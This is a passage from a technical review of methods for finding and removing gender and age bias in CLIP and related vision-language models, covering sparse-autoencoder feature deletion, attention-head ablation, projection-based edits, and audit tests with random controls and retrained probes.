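The team tested three ways to choose the features. The first trains a classifier to guess gender from all the features and takes those with the largest weights. The second, Stylist, takes the features whose values differ most between men and women. The third matches features to words by checking which features rise and fall with CLIP's similarity scores for "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female".

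They measured the KL divergence between the gender make-up of the top 500 CelebA search results and that of the whole collection. They also measured how well CLIP could still recognise hair colour in the group where it did worst (0.5 is chance). Without any edit, the divergence was 0.114 and the hair-colour score was 0.755. The table gives each divergence followed by the hair-colour score in brackets.

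| How the team chose the features | Ordinary deletion | All encoder directions projected out | One combined axis projected out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights | 0.260 (0.521) | 0.056 (0.632) | 0.104 (0.751) |
| Largest group differences (Stylist) | 0.061 (0.528) | 0.035 (0.629) | 0.079 (0.752) |
| Match with gender words | 0.101 (0.748) | 0.165 (0.744) | 0.123 (0.753) |

The paper mainly compares ordinary deletion, with a divergence of 0.260, to the combined axis, with 0.079, but these results also use different features. When both methods used the Stylist features, deletion gave a lower divergence than the combined axis but reduced hair-colour recognition almost to chance. Deletion therefore does not always make bias worse, and the advantage of projection on CelebA is that it keeps useful information.

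The figure of 0.260 is also imprecise, with a confidence interval of about 0.11 to 0.41 that includes the starting value. MaxSkew gives stronger evidence that this deletion did harm, because it rose from 0.294 to 0.574 and its interval stays well above the original value. On FairFace, however, deleting features chosen by classifier weights lowered the divergence from 0.130 to 0.057, while Select-and-Project reached 0.048.

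### When the name picks the wrong feature

The bottom row of the table directly tests whether readable names can guide an edit. Features that matched the words for each gender were poor targets. Projecting out all their encoder directions raised the divergence from 0.114 to 0.165, and projecting out the combined axis still left it slightly above 0.114. On FairFace, projecting out word-matched features raised the divergence from 0.130 to 0.346.

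Deletion gave more mixed results. It lowered the divergence only to 0.101, but it lowered MaxSkew from 0.294 to 0.237, about as much as the best alternatives. Words were therefore of some use for finding features but unreliable, and features that differed between labelled groups were better choices on most measures.

The way the program matched features to words may partly explain the poor result. A score for "a photo of a male" depends on how much the picture looks like a photograph of a person, as well as on the person's gender. A feature that detects clear portraits could therefore match both the male and female phrases. Subtracting the female score from the male score before matching would cancel much of this effect, as subtracting a neutral phrase did in Hausladen and colleagues' audit of adjectives. Bărbălau and colleagues did not test this, so a better way of matching features to words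 might still work.

Their successful edit is also harder for an auditor to interpret, because the combined axis is a weighted mixture of 16 features chosen from group labels without anyone inspecting what they mean. The autoencoder still helped to find that axis. When the team instead removed a gender direction learned directly from the embeddings, the divergence was 0.146, compared with 0.079 for Select-and-Project. They suggest that limiting the axis to a few features prevents it from using accidental correlations in the data. Combining the method with BendVLM, which adjusts the search text, lowered the divergence to 0.010.

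### How one concept spreads over several features

Even a correctly named feature may cover only part of its concept. One reason is feature splitting, in which a larger autoencoder replaces a general feature with several narrower ones. Another is absorption, in which a general feature stops responding to cases that a narrower one covers. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a feature for female names that responds to "Mary" and "Jane" but not to "Lily", because "Lily" has its own feature.

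The penalty on active features encourages an autoencoder to fold a general concept into a more specific feature. Suppose it has one feature for "woman" and one for "nurse's uniform". A picture of a female nurse activates both, for a penalty of 2. If the second feature changes to "woman in a nurse's uniform", that feature alone can represent the picture, which reduces the penalty to 1 with no loss of accuracy. The "woman" feature then stays at zero for female nurses, so a developer who deleted it would leave gender in the embeddings of the pictures where the stereotype matters.

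The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) includes a proof that absorption can lower the penalty in this way. The proof covers a simplified case with two features and does not show that training always produces absorption. Published estimates of how often absorption happens also depend on thresholds that researchers set by hand. But the survey points out a problem with naming a feature from the images that activate it most. Those images can all show the right concept while the feature misses many other cases of it. An and colleagues used such images as evidence that their social neurons were pure, but this check can't reveal the cases a neuron misses.

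Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, found similar gaps in images. They studied DINOv2, an image model that produces an embedding for each small patch of a picture. Features for grass or a staircase often missed some patches, and neighbouring patches of the same object were covered by different features. For each type of object, they compared the feature that detected it best with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the full embeddings. With one common sparse autoencoder design, the best feature's score was only 57.5% of the probe's.

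The paper gives two causes. When only a limited number of features can be active, fragments or mixtures of concepts can reproduce an embedding more accurately than whole concepts can. Standard training also treats each patch separately, so shuffling a picture's patches would not change the training error. Adding a term that encourages neighbouring patches to share features raised the relative score from 57.5% to 65.4%, but it made the reconstructions less accurate and left most of the difference between a single feature and the probe.

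The second cause does not apply to DeBiasLens's search experiments or to Select-and-Project, because both use one embedding for the whole picture, but the first cause could. Mencattini and colleagues studied objects and surfaces and did not test deletion. Their findings explain how deleting a feature could leave most of a concept in place, but do not show that this happened with gender in CLIP.

More direct evidence on gender comes from an ordinary image classifier. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, 2026) used a classifier that tells blond from other hair in CelebA and relies partly on gender. They split its internal activations into ten parts for each class, without using gender labels, then calculated how the activations would have to change to correct each mistake. They considered a part suspicious if the corrections tended to add it for blond people the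 classifier had missed and remove it for people wrongly labelled blond.

The method flagged about three parts on average. None of the parts had a correlation above 0.4 with gender, so an auditor looking for "the gender feature" would not have found one. Suppressing several of the highest-ranked parts together still raised worst-group accuracy by up to 10.4 points. The parts worth deleting were those that contributed to mistakes, and their connection with gender was too weak to be apparent from their names.

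## Finding and switching off the attention heads that carry bias

CLIP's image encoder has hundreds of attention heads, parallel units whose outputs add up to the embedding, so an auditor can split the embedding into parts without training a sparse autoencoder. The auditor can label each head with text, switch off the ones that seem to carry information about gender, and check whether the model's predictions change. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) did this with photographs of people at work. Switching off four heads made CLIP better at recognising female doctors but worse at recognising nurses.

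### Why an image embedding is a sum

The image encoder in these versions of CLIP is a transformer. It cuts a picture into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and adds one extra list, the class token, which eventually becomes the embedding. Each layer has two parts. Attention heads bring information from the patches into the class token, and a small network called an MLP then processes the result. Both parts add their output to the class token instead of overwriting it, so the final embedding is a sum:

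embedding = P × (starting class token + all head outputs + all MLP outputs)

P is a table of weights that converts the total into the space shared by CLIP's image and text embeddings. Multiplying each term by P and then adding the results is the same as multiplying the total by P, so each head makes its own contribution to the image embedding. Because that contribution is in the same space as text embeddings, an auditor can compare it with any phrase. CLIP also rescales the total before applying P, but a program can record the scale for each image and apply it to every term.

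ViT-L/14, one of the larger versions of CLIP, has 384 attention heads, 16 in each of its 24 layers. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) used mean ablation to find out which parts of the model matter. Mean ablation replaces a part's output with its average over many pictures, so that the output no longer depends on the picture. Replacing all the MLP outputs lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%, and replacing every attention layer before the last four also had little effect. That leaves the 64 heads in the last four layers to explain. The test measures only what each part adds directly to the embedding, so an early head could still matter by changing what later heads receive.

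### Labelling heads with TextSpan

Gandelsman and colleagues' labelling method, TextSpan, starts from about 3,500 descriptions written by ChatGPT and works on one head at a time:

1. Record the head's output for each picture in a large collection.
2. Multiply each output by the embedding of each description (a dot product), which measures how far the output points in the description's direction.
3. Choose the description whose values vary most from picture to picture.
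4. Remove that direction from the outputs and from the remaining descriptions, then repeat to find the next label.

The method favors descriptions that fit some pictures better than others, because one that fits every picture equally well doesn't show what the head distinguishes. For one head, the top three descriptions were "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval". For layer 21, head 2 (L21H2), the top two were "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a man". The next two were "Energetic children" and "An image with dogs", so even this head is not only about gender. Many other heads have lists with no clear theme.

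To test the labels, Gandelsman and colleagues switched off the heads labelled with places and classified Waterbirds, the bird pictures with misleading backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. For comparison, they switched off ten random heads, repeated this five times and kept the best result, 57.7%. The labels helped considerably, but a lucky random choice could have produced about 10 of the 25 points. For two other sizes of CLIP, switching off the labelled heads beat the best random set by only 5 and 6 points.

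*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* extends this kind of labelling to other image transformers.

### Ranking heads by gender and occupation

Yasser and colleagues applied these tools to ViT-L/14, using 25,416 photographs from FACET that show people in 42 occupations. The audit had six steps:

1. Write five texts for each occupation and for each demographic category (male, female, non-binary, young, middle-aged and older), and average their embeddings.
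2. For each head and occupation, average the head's output over all the photographs of that occupation.
3. Compute the cosine between this average and the occupation's text, and between it and each demographic text.
4. Flag the head if, for at least one occupation, one demographic category stands out clearly from the next strongest and the similarity with the occupation is not negligible.
5. Replace the flagged heads' outputs with their averages over all the photographs, and classify the photographs again.
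6. Repeat step 5 ten times with random heads from the same layers.

They also ran TextSpan with the occupations and demographic categories added to its list of descriptions, to see whether gender words would appear among a head's top labels.

Steps 1 to 4 flagged four heads for gender: L21H2, L21H10, L22H14 and L23H4. This alone does not show that they cause bias, because a head that accurately detects men will be similar to the word "man" for any occupation whose photographs mostly show men. Step 5 tests whether the classifier uses these heads when it chooses an occupation.

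### Cramér's V

Yasser and colleagues measured bias with Cramér's V, here the strength of the association between a person's gender and the predicted occupation. It is 0 when men and women receive each label at the same rate, and 1 when no label goes to both men and women. The calculation compares the observed counts with those expected if gender made no difference:

χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² ÷ expected

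V = √(χ² ÷ (N × (m − 1)))

N is the number of photographs and m is the number of groups or the number of labels, whichever is smaller. With two genders, m − 1 is 1.

FACET has 180 photographs of male doctors and 179 of female doctors. CLIP labelled 37.2% of the men as doctors and 39.4% as nurses. For the women, the figures were 13.4% and 78.2%. Converted into counts, with all other labels combined, the results are:

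| Predicted label | Men | Men, expected | Women | Women, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 67 | 45.6 | 24 | 45.4 |
| Nurse | 71 | 105.8 | 140 | 105.2 |
| Anything else | 42 | 28.6 | 15 | 28.4 |

CLIP labelled 91 of the 359 people as doctors, or 25.3%, so the expected number of men labelled as doctors is 25.3% of 180, or 45.6. Summing the six terms gives a χ² of about 55.7. Dividing by 359 gives 0.155, and the square root is 0.39. The paper's figure, calculated with all the labels kept separate, is 0.399.

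V does not show which group receives a label more often or whether the labels are correct, so an auditor should also report the counts. Chance also raises V, especially when there are many labels and few photographs. Even if CLIP had spread these 359 people over 15 labels without regard to gender, V would typically be about 0.2.

### What switching off the heads changed

The table shows what happened to the photographs of doctors.

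| Heads switched off | V | Men labelled doctor | Men labelled nurse | Women labelled doctor | Women labelled nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.399 | 37.2% | 39.4% | 13.4% | 78.2% |
| L23H4 | 0.237 | 38.3% | 37.8% | 26.3% | 60.9% |
| L21H2 | 0.355 | 36.7% | 39.4% | 14.0% | 74.3% |
| L21H10 | 0.356 | 37.8% | 38.9% | 16.2% | 73.7% |
| L22H14 | 0.402 | 36.7% | 39.4% | 13.4% | 78.8% |
| All four | 0.212 | 38.3% | 36.7% | 29.6% | 55.3% |

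L23H4, in the final layer, produced most of the change by itself. Its TextSpan labels include "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a man". L22H14 had almost no effect, and its first labels in Gandelsman and colleagues' list are "A silver color" and "Play of light and shadow". The similarity ranking had flagged both heads, so here the text labels were a better guide to which head had the larger effect.

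With all four heads off, the number of female doctors labelled as nurses fell from 140 to 99. The number correctly labelled as doctors rose from 24 to 53, and 12 more received some other wrong label. The net shift was therefore mostly to the correct label, which random damage to the model would be unlikely to produce. But CLIP still labelled more than half of them as nurses.

Over all 42 occupations, switching off the flagged heads lowered V from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy slightly, from 64.30% to 64.72%. Switching off four random heads left V at 0.381 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002, so the flagged heads had a larger effect than typical heads in the same layers.

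The size of the overall effect is harder to interpret than the results for individual occupations. The overall V of 0.381 can't be an average over occupations, because even the five most biased occupations average only 0.336. Yasser and colleagues may have calculated it from a single table of all the photographs. In that case, part of it would reflect the different jobs that men and women have in FACET, and even a perfect classifier would score above zero.

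### Age bias

The same procedure did not reduce age bias. It flagged three heads, and switching them off changed V for age only from 0.224 to 0.222. Guards had the largest age gap of any occupation, with CLIP correctly labelling 89.3% of young guards and 44.8% of older guards. Switching off the three heads left the accuracy for older guards unchanged, and V for guards rose from 0.238 to 0.247.

Yasser and colleagues suggest that CLIP spreads information about age over more heads than information about gender, but acknowledge that their ranking may simply work less well for age. The texts for middle age included "Adult" and "Grown-up", which also describe older people, so they may not have separated the age groups well enough for the ranking to work. Age bias was also less common, with statistically significant differences in 7 of the 42 occupations, compared with 19 for gender. The guard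 result depends on 29 photographs of older people, too few to detect a modest improvement.

### Why this is a diagnosis and not a remedy

Yasser and colleagues present the method as a way to locate bias and advise against using it to remove bias. When they switched off the gender heads, accuracy rose for 11 of the 19 occupations with significant gender bias, fell for 7 and did not change for 1. It fell most for nurses, by 5.4 percentage points. CLIP had recognised 83.1% of female nurses but only 44.9% of male ones, so its success with nurses depended partly on the same cue that made it mislabel female doctors.

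An edit can also reverse a gap. CLIP originally recognised 41.5% of male craftspeople and 31.6% of female ones. With the four heads switched off, it recognised 38.6% of the men and 41.1% of the women. The new gap is smaller but favours women, and nothing in the method would prevent a stronger edit from widening it.

Mean ablation removes everything that a head contributes. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) instead split each head's weights into 64 directions, label each direction with a few words, and remove only the unwanted ones. On Waterbirds, removing directions related to backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 70.6%, compared with 68.0% for setting the outputs of whole heads to zero. However, Gandelsman and colleagues had reached 72.9% with mean ablation of whole heads, so removing individual directions is not clearly better. Gentile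 and colleagues tested their method on backgrounds and unsafe images, but not on gender.

### The circular choice of thresholds

Step 4 of the audit needs one threshold for how far one demographic category must stand out and another for how similar the head must be to the occupation. Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 combinations of the two. For each combination, they switched off the flagged heads and measured V and accuracy on the FACET photographs. They kept the one with the lowest V among those that did not reduce accuracy. Because they selected for low V, the selection itself partly accounts for any reduction in V on the same photographs.

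They point out that the search chose thresholds rather than individual heads, and that switching off random heads did not reduce V. But the random control is weaker than it looks, because nobody selected the best random set from many attempts. A fairer control would take the best of as many random sets as there were different sets of flagged heads. It would be even simpler to choose the thresholds on half of the photographs and measure V on the other half.

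Despite the circularity, the audit gives good evidence that L23H4 affects the predictions. The change in the doctors' labels is too large to be an accident of the search, and it was mostly toward the correct label. The audit gives much weaker evidence that ranking heads by text similarity is a reliable way to find such heads, because a search that switched off one head at a time and measured V might have found L23H4 just as easily, without comparing any head with words for gender.

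### Locate-Then-Correct

*Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) also identified L23H4 with a different method, Locate-Then-Correct, which ranked it as the top gender head in ViT-L/14. The method finds heads from the model's mistakes instead of from text. It uses pictures in which a misleading cue, such as gender, points to the wrong answer. Heads that contribute more when the model gets these pictures wrong count as gender heads, and heads that contribute more when it gets them right count as occupation heads. Yeo and colleagues used artificially generated pictures of workers rather than FACET, so the agreement is good evidence that this head's role is not specific to one dataset or ranking method.

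The method then makes two edits. It replaces the gender heads' outputs with their averages, and it amplifies evidence about the occupation within the occupation heads. For the second edit, GPT-4o lists visual differences between two occupations. The difference between the two text embeddings for each item gives a direction u, and the program changes the head's output z as follows:

edited z = z + ((z·u) ÷ (u·u)) u

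This doubles the part of the output along u and leaves the rest unchanged. It is the opposite of the projection in Select-and-Project, which removes a gender direction.

Yeo and colleagues measured the difference in accuracy between pictures of men and women. These are the average gaps, in percentage points, for the ten occupations on which each original model was most biased:

| Edit | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
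|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 54.7 | 67.7 |
| Gender heads replaced by averages | 43.9 | 43.7 | 59.5 |
| Occupation heads amplified | 18.2 | 24.8 | 30.3 |
| Both edits | 10.0 | 18.0 | 27.4 |
| Both edits, on random heads | 30.5 | 35.3 | 33.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from amplifying evidence about the occupation. Switching off the gender heads alone reduced the gap less than applying both edits to randomly chosen heads did.

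Editing random heads did well partly because the ten occupations had the largest gaps in the original model, so almost any change to the model would tend to shrink them. The test also measured only the gap, which can narrow because the model gets worse at recognising both groups. On Waterbirds, where the team did report accuracy, the same random edits cut ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy from 44.5% to 15.2%. Across all the test occupations, random edits increased ViT-L/14's gender gap from 12.9 to 14.6 points, while editing the chosen heads reduced it to 9.8. The choice of heads therefore mattered, but less than the results for the ten worst occupations suggest.

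Yeo and colleagues also tested photo search on FairFace with words such as "evil" and "smart". This test has no occupation to amplify, so they switched off only the gender heads. Gender MaxSkew in the top 1,000 results fell from 0.313 to 0.168 for ViT-B/16, but only from 0.301 to 0.262 for ViT-L/14 and from 0.133 to 0.120 for ViT-H/14. Adjusting the search text, without changing any heads, lowered it further for ViT-L/14, to 0.214.

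One of their findings suggests why gender bias is hard to remove without also weakening the model's ability to recognise gender. On Waterbirds, the heads that link backgrounds with types of bird were different from those that recognise backgrounds, so a developer could switch off the first group and keep most of the model's ability to recognise a forest or a lake. For gender, the same heads carried the bias and recognised gender, so switching them off would make the model worse at telling whether a picture shows a man or a woman, which a user searching for "a female surgeon" needs it to do.

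### Whether heads with clear labels carry more bias

*Pruning the Paradox* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) argues that the easiest heads to interpret are also the main source of social bias. It uses the Concept Consistency Score to measure how clear a head's role is. ChatGPT reads a head's top five TextSpan labels and names the concept they share, such as "colors". Three language models then judge whether each label fits the concept. The score is the number of labels, from 0 to 5, that all three accept.

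Heads that scored 5 were important for accuracy. Switching them off in OpenAI's ViT-B/16 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 68.2% to 51.7%, while switching off heads that scored 0 or 1 lowered it only to 65.4%. The team then searched FairFace for 104 occupations. With the high-scoring heads off, gender MaxSkew fell in all six models, by 0.001 to 0.039. Race MaxSkew fell in five models, by up to 0.09, and rose slightly in the sixth.

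These results do not show that high-scoring heads carry more bias than others. Madasu and colleagues tested the effect of switching off low-scoring and random heads on accuracy, but they report no such results for bias. Removing up to a third of the heads in the last four layers makes a model less sensitive to many things, and gender may be only one of them. Sixteen heads in OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 5. Nine of these had the concept "locations" and none had a concept related to gender, yet switching off all 16 lowered gender MaxSkew from 0.347 to 0.322. Either some of these heads respond to gender despite their assigned concepts, or the skew fell because the edit damaged the model generally. Switching off 16 random heads would help distinguish these explanations.

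### When inner layers and answers disagree

A head's output goes directly into CLIP's embedding. In a generative model, the image passes through many more layers before the model produces a word, and gender information in the middle of the network may not match the answer. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, examined this in four open models, using 60 generated pictures of workers for each of 15 occupations. The pictures hid the workers' faces and other signs of gender.

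When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned gender. When told to guess "male" or "female", the models usually answered "male". Each of the four models called at least 88% of the hairdressers male, although 92% of US hairdressers are women. Makeup artists were the only group that every model labeled mostly female.

The researchers projected the model's representation of each image patch, at each layer, into its text embedding space. They then found the 20 nearest words in a balanced list of male and female terms, such as "father" and "mother", and scored the patch from −1 (all male) to +1 (all female). A picture's score is the average over the 5% of its patches that lean most strongly in either direction.

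For firefighters and construction workers, the inner layers leaned male throughout. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the middle layers leaned female, but this lean largely disappeared in the last layers, and the models' answers were mostly "male". A milder form of the pattern was present in a version of Qwen2-VL from before instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, so that training seems to have strengthened the pattern without creating it.

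Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested whether Qwen2-VL's middle layers affect its answers by removing a gender direction from the image patches at layer 16. The share of nurses whom the model called female fell from 65% to 30%, and the share of preschool teachers fell from 60% to 40%. With only 20 pictures per occupation, the drop for nurses is from 13 pictures to 6. In a second experiment, adding a female direction changed "male" answers to "female", while adding a random direction of the same size did not. These results are good evidence that the model uses the gender information in its middle layers.

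The claim that the last layers suppress female associations has less support. The model produces its answer from the text that follows the image, and that text can draw on the image patches at every earlier layer. The patches' final values do not feed into the answer, so the fading lean may partly reflect information that the model has already used. The conversion into text space could also be less accurate in some layers, a possibility the researchers did not test directly. The pictures may also contain slight cues to a male build, since only one person checked that they were ambiguous.

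The layer 16 experiment also shows how an edit based on inner layers can backfire. Removing gender information made the model more likely to call a nurse male instead of making it neutral, because it defaulted to "male" when it had little else to go on. An auditor who looked only at the inner score would have recorded a success, since the edit removed most of the female lean for nurses. Open-ended descriptions alone probably wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the model rarely mentioned gender in them.

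## Testing whether an edit has removed the bias

An edit can lower a bias score without removing the concept it targets. In several of the experiments described so far, random edits did almost as well as carefully chosen ones, and switching off four attention heads helped CLIP recognise female doctors but made it worse at recognising nurses. Six tests can expose such problems. The first two are quick, and a bad result on either may make the rest unnecessary.

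| Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| 1. Compare the edit with a method that uses no readable concepts | The other method removes more bias for the same loss of accuracy |
| 2. Make a random edit of equal size | Bias falls about as much |
| 3. Use prompts and images that played no part in the edit | The improvement shrinks or disappears |
| 4. Train a new probe on the edited embeddings | The probe recovers the attribute, overall or within one class |
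| 5. Measure bias on other protected attributes | One of them gets worse |
| 6. Measure accuracy, overall and for each group | The model loses useful information, or one group loses more than the others |

How serious a failed test is depends on what the developer claims. If a probe can still recover gender after the edit, the developer can't claim to have removed gender information, but search results may be more balanced than before.

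### Projecting out a direction defined by words

The simplest baseline for the first test requires no training. The developer takes two texts that differ only in the protected attribute, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", and subtracts one embedding from the other. The result, a, is a gender direction. The edit removes the part of a text embedding e that lies along it, with the same formula as Select-and-Project:

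edited e = e − ((e·a) ÷ (a·a)) a

With several pairs of texts, the differences become the columns of a table A, and the edited embedding is e − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀe.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, the first for medical work and the second for gender. "Male doctor" is (0.8, 0.6), "female doctor" is (0.8, −0.6) and plain "doctor" is (0.96, 0.28). "Doctor" has a similarity of 0.94 to the male text and 0.60 to the female one. The gender direction is (0, 1.2), so the projection sets the second number to zero. After rescaling to length 1, "doctor" becomes (1, 0), and its similarity to both texts is 0.8.

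Hirota, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SANER*, describe a common version that projects out the embeddings of the gendered texts instead of the difference between them. In the example, those two embeddings span the whole plane, so projecting them out would leave nothing of "doctor". A real embedding has hundreds of numbers and would lose less, but it would still lose whatever the gendered texts have in common.

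Projection also removes gender when the prompt specifies one. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* tests the image generator Stable Diffusion on five prompts that named a gender and that it handled poorly. The requested gender appeared in 75.4% of the original model's images, but in only 53.4% after projection.

### BendVLM and SANER

*BendVLM* (Gerych, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a text can be equally similar to "male doctor" and "female doctor" and still match photographs of male doctors better than photographs of female doctors. In the two-number example, suppose the average photograph of a male doctor is (0.7, 0.3) and that of a female doctor is (0.5, −0.3). The edited text, (1, 0), scores 0.7 with the first and 0.5 with the second.

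BendVLM therefore has two steps. When a query arrives, a language model writes a version of it for each group, and the program projects out the resulting directions. The program then searches a reference collection, labelled by group, for the photographs of each group that best match the query, and makes the smallest change to the text embedding that gives it the same average score with each set. With two groups, this second step is a projection that removes the direction between the two average photographs. In the example, that direction is (0.2, 0.6) and the text becomes (0.9, −0.3), which scores 0.54 with both averages. The text now leans slightly female, which offsets the advantage of the male photographs. The scores are sure to be equal only for the reference photographs, so an auditor still has to test others.

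SANER is a small layer that corrects text embeddings. It is trained on ordinary captions and needs no photographs labelled by group. A program replaces gendered words in the captions with neutral ones, so that "A woman is eating salad" becomes "A person is eating salad", and also writes a male and a female version. Training moves the neutral text's embedding until it is equally similar to both gendered versions. Two other training terms keep the original captions' embeddings close to where they were, so a search for "a female doctor" should still find women.

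### The closed-form method of March 2026

The closed-form method removes only part of the attribute, to limit the damage. GPT-5 writes several versions of a prompt for each group, such as "a male doctor" and "a masculine doctor", and the program averages their embeddings. The differences between the group averages define the attribute's directions. An embedding of length 1 splits into a part of length s along these directions and a remainder of length c.

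Full projection deletes the first part, which lowers the similarity between the edited and original embeddings from 1 to c. The closed-form method keeps a part of length α and chooses α so that:

α ÷ s = loss of similarity to the original ÷ (1 − c)

The formula makes the share of the attribute that remains equal to the share of the maximum loss of similarity that the edit incurs. For "doctor" in the example, s is 0.28 and c is 0.96. The solution is α = 0.108, so 39% of the gender part remains, and the similarity to the original falls by 0.015 instead of the maximum 0.04. For other embeddings, the formula leaves between about 38% and 50% of the attribute in place.

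The method guarantees that if the edit lowers an image embedding's similarity to its original by ℓ₁ and a text embedding's by ℓ₂, the score between image and text changes by at most √(2ℓ₁) + √(2ℓ₂). This limit is too loose to protect a classifier's accuracy. If each similarity falls by 0.015, the limit is about 0.35, while CLIP's scores for matching images and texts are often only 0.2 or 0.3. The paper states that the guarantee covers the geometry of the embeddings, not performance on a task.

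The measured results are better than the guarantee. In searches of Flickr30K, a set of captioned photographs, the closed-form method lowered gender MaxSkew from 0.203 to 0.118, and the right photograph was among the top five results 90.4% of the time, compared with 91.0% before the edit. Projection lowered MaxSkew to 0.141, but the success rate fell to 84.4%. The closed-form method reduced bias much less in classification by occupation on FACET, where the average accuracy gap between men and women fell from 8.9 to 8.3 percentage points.

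### What readability costs and gains

Several of these methods were tested the same way, by searching FairFace with neutral texts. The DeBiasLens figures are for deleting sparse autoencoder features from the text encoder. They come from a separate study, but its scores for the original model were within 0.01 of those in the first row.

| Gender MaxSkew on FairFace | Adjectives | Occupations | Activities |
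|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.229 | 0.337 | 0.195 |
| Projection | 0.154 | 0.374 | 0.150 |
| Learned prompt (Berg and colleagues) | 0.123 | 0.299 | 0.200 |
| SANER | 0.089 | 0.145 | 0.077 |
| DeBiasLens, text encoder edited | 0.071 | 0.162 | 0.142 |

The readable edit does better than projection on all three kinds of text. Compared with the readable edit, SANER does slightly worse on adjectives, slightly better on occupations and much better on activities. Making the edit readable therefore sacrifices little on adjectives and occupations. A concept bottleneck sacrifices more, since in Tong and colleagues' experiment it was 2.6 points less accurate than a direct classifier before anyone edited it.

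A readable edit gives auditors a specific claim to check. A developer who deletes a "female" feature can show which pictures activate it, and an auditor can look for pictures of women that don't. SANER's correction has no parts to inspect. But if the feature's name is wrong, or deleting a random feature works as well, a readable edit gives the auditor false confidence. A developer who only needs balanced search results may do better with SANER.

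### A random edit of equal size

A random edit used as a control should remove as many features, heads or directions as the real edit, from the same layers. Choosing these at random can make the control too weak, because many parts of a model are nearly inactive. A better control repeats the whole procedure with the group labels shuffled among the people. The resulting edit has the same form and uses the same data, but is unrelated to the attribute.

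Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap*, used this control on medical images. Among patients matched for age, removing the directions for age and sex from an early layer of one image model lowered performance at detecting an enlarged heart by 0.023. Removing directions built from shuffled ages and sexes lowered it by 0.024. Because matching kept age from predicting the disease, the first loss would have looked, without the control, like evidence that an enlarged heart and ageing change an X-ray in similar ways.

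The auditor should repeat the shuffle many times and check that the real edit does better than nearly all the shuffled ones. If the developer tried many settings and kept the best, the auditor should try the same number for each shuffled edit and keep the best of those.

### New prompts and new images

An edit built from one set of prompts can increase bias on another set. In the table above, projection reduced the skew for adjectives by about a third but increased it for occupations. An auditor who tested only adjectives like "smart" would have missed the increase.

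Results also depend on the images. Berg and colleagues trained their prompt on UTKFace, a set of face photographs, where it cut MaxSkew by 35%. On FairFace, another set of face photographs, the prompt cut MaxSkew by only 8%.

Edits lose more of their effect when the new pictures show whole people in ordinary scenes. In *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024) trained an edit on FairFace that lowered gender MaxSkew from 0.218 to 0.080 on that dataset, but only from 0.478 to 0.446 on FACET. An edit trained on cropped faces may miss gender cues in clothing or posture.

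Adapting the model to each search can reduce bias. In *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2026) briefly retrain the text encoder for every query, rewarding a balanced set of matches, and then reset it. Using UTKFace to define the groups, they lowered gender MaxSkew on FACET from 0.478 to 0.053. Age MaxSkew barely changed, from 0.744 to 0.742, perhaps because signs of age are harder to see in small or distant faces. Each adapted query took 467 milliseconds instead of 4.5.

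### Different biases in images and text

CLIP's two encoders can encode different stereotypes, so an auditor should test each separately. Zhang and colleagues measured association effect sizes within the image embeddings and within the text embeddings. The image encoder showed a statistically significant association of men with careers and women with family. The text encoder's strongest biases concerned race and the association between gender and science. The gender-science effect had opposite signs in the two encoders, although the image result was not statistically significant.

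Copying an edit from one encoder to the other can therefore do harm. An earlier method, CLIP-clip, finds the positions in the image embedding that contain the most information about gender and deletes the same positions from the text embedding. In one version of CLIP, this reduced the share of captions that retrieved their photograph in the top five results from 83.5% to 76.2%. Zhang and colleagues instead train a module to estimate the biased part of each embedding, make the two estimates agree, and subtract them. Their edit lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point.

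Studies disagree about which encoder matters more. In *Freeze and Reveal* (2025), debiasing only CLIP's image encoder closed the gender gap in one test and left a gap of 0.08 in another, almost the same as debiasing both encoders (0.07). For PaliGemma2, a generative model from Google, debiasing the text encoder alone reduced the gap to 0.01. The closed-form method lowered MaxSkew on Flickr30K to about 0.13 when it edited either CLIP encoder alone, and to 0.118 when it edited both. DeBiasLens usually did worse when it edited both encoders than when it edited one. The safest course is to try editing the image encoder, the text encoder, and both on the intended task.

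### Training a new probe

The auditor should train the probe on the edited embeddings. A probe trained on the original embeddings may fail only because the edit has moved the information somewhere else. A small neural network may also find information that a linear probe misses. A linear probe multiplies each number in the embedding by a fixed weight and adds up the results, while a neural network can also use combinations of numbers.

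Linear erasure is designed to defeat linear probes. A widely used method, LEACE, gives the groups the same average embedding while changing the embeddings as little as possible. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, write it as:

edited x = x − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (x − μ)

Here μ is the average embedding and Σ is a table of how the numbers in the embeddings vary together. Read from right to left, the formula subtracts the average and rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction. P then picks out the part along the direction in which the groups' averages differ, and Σ^½ undoes the rescaling. The program subtracts this part from the original embedding.

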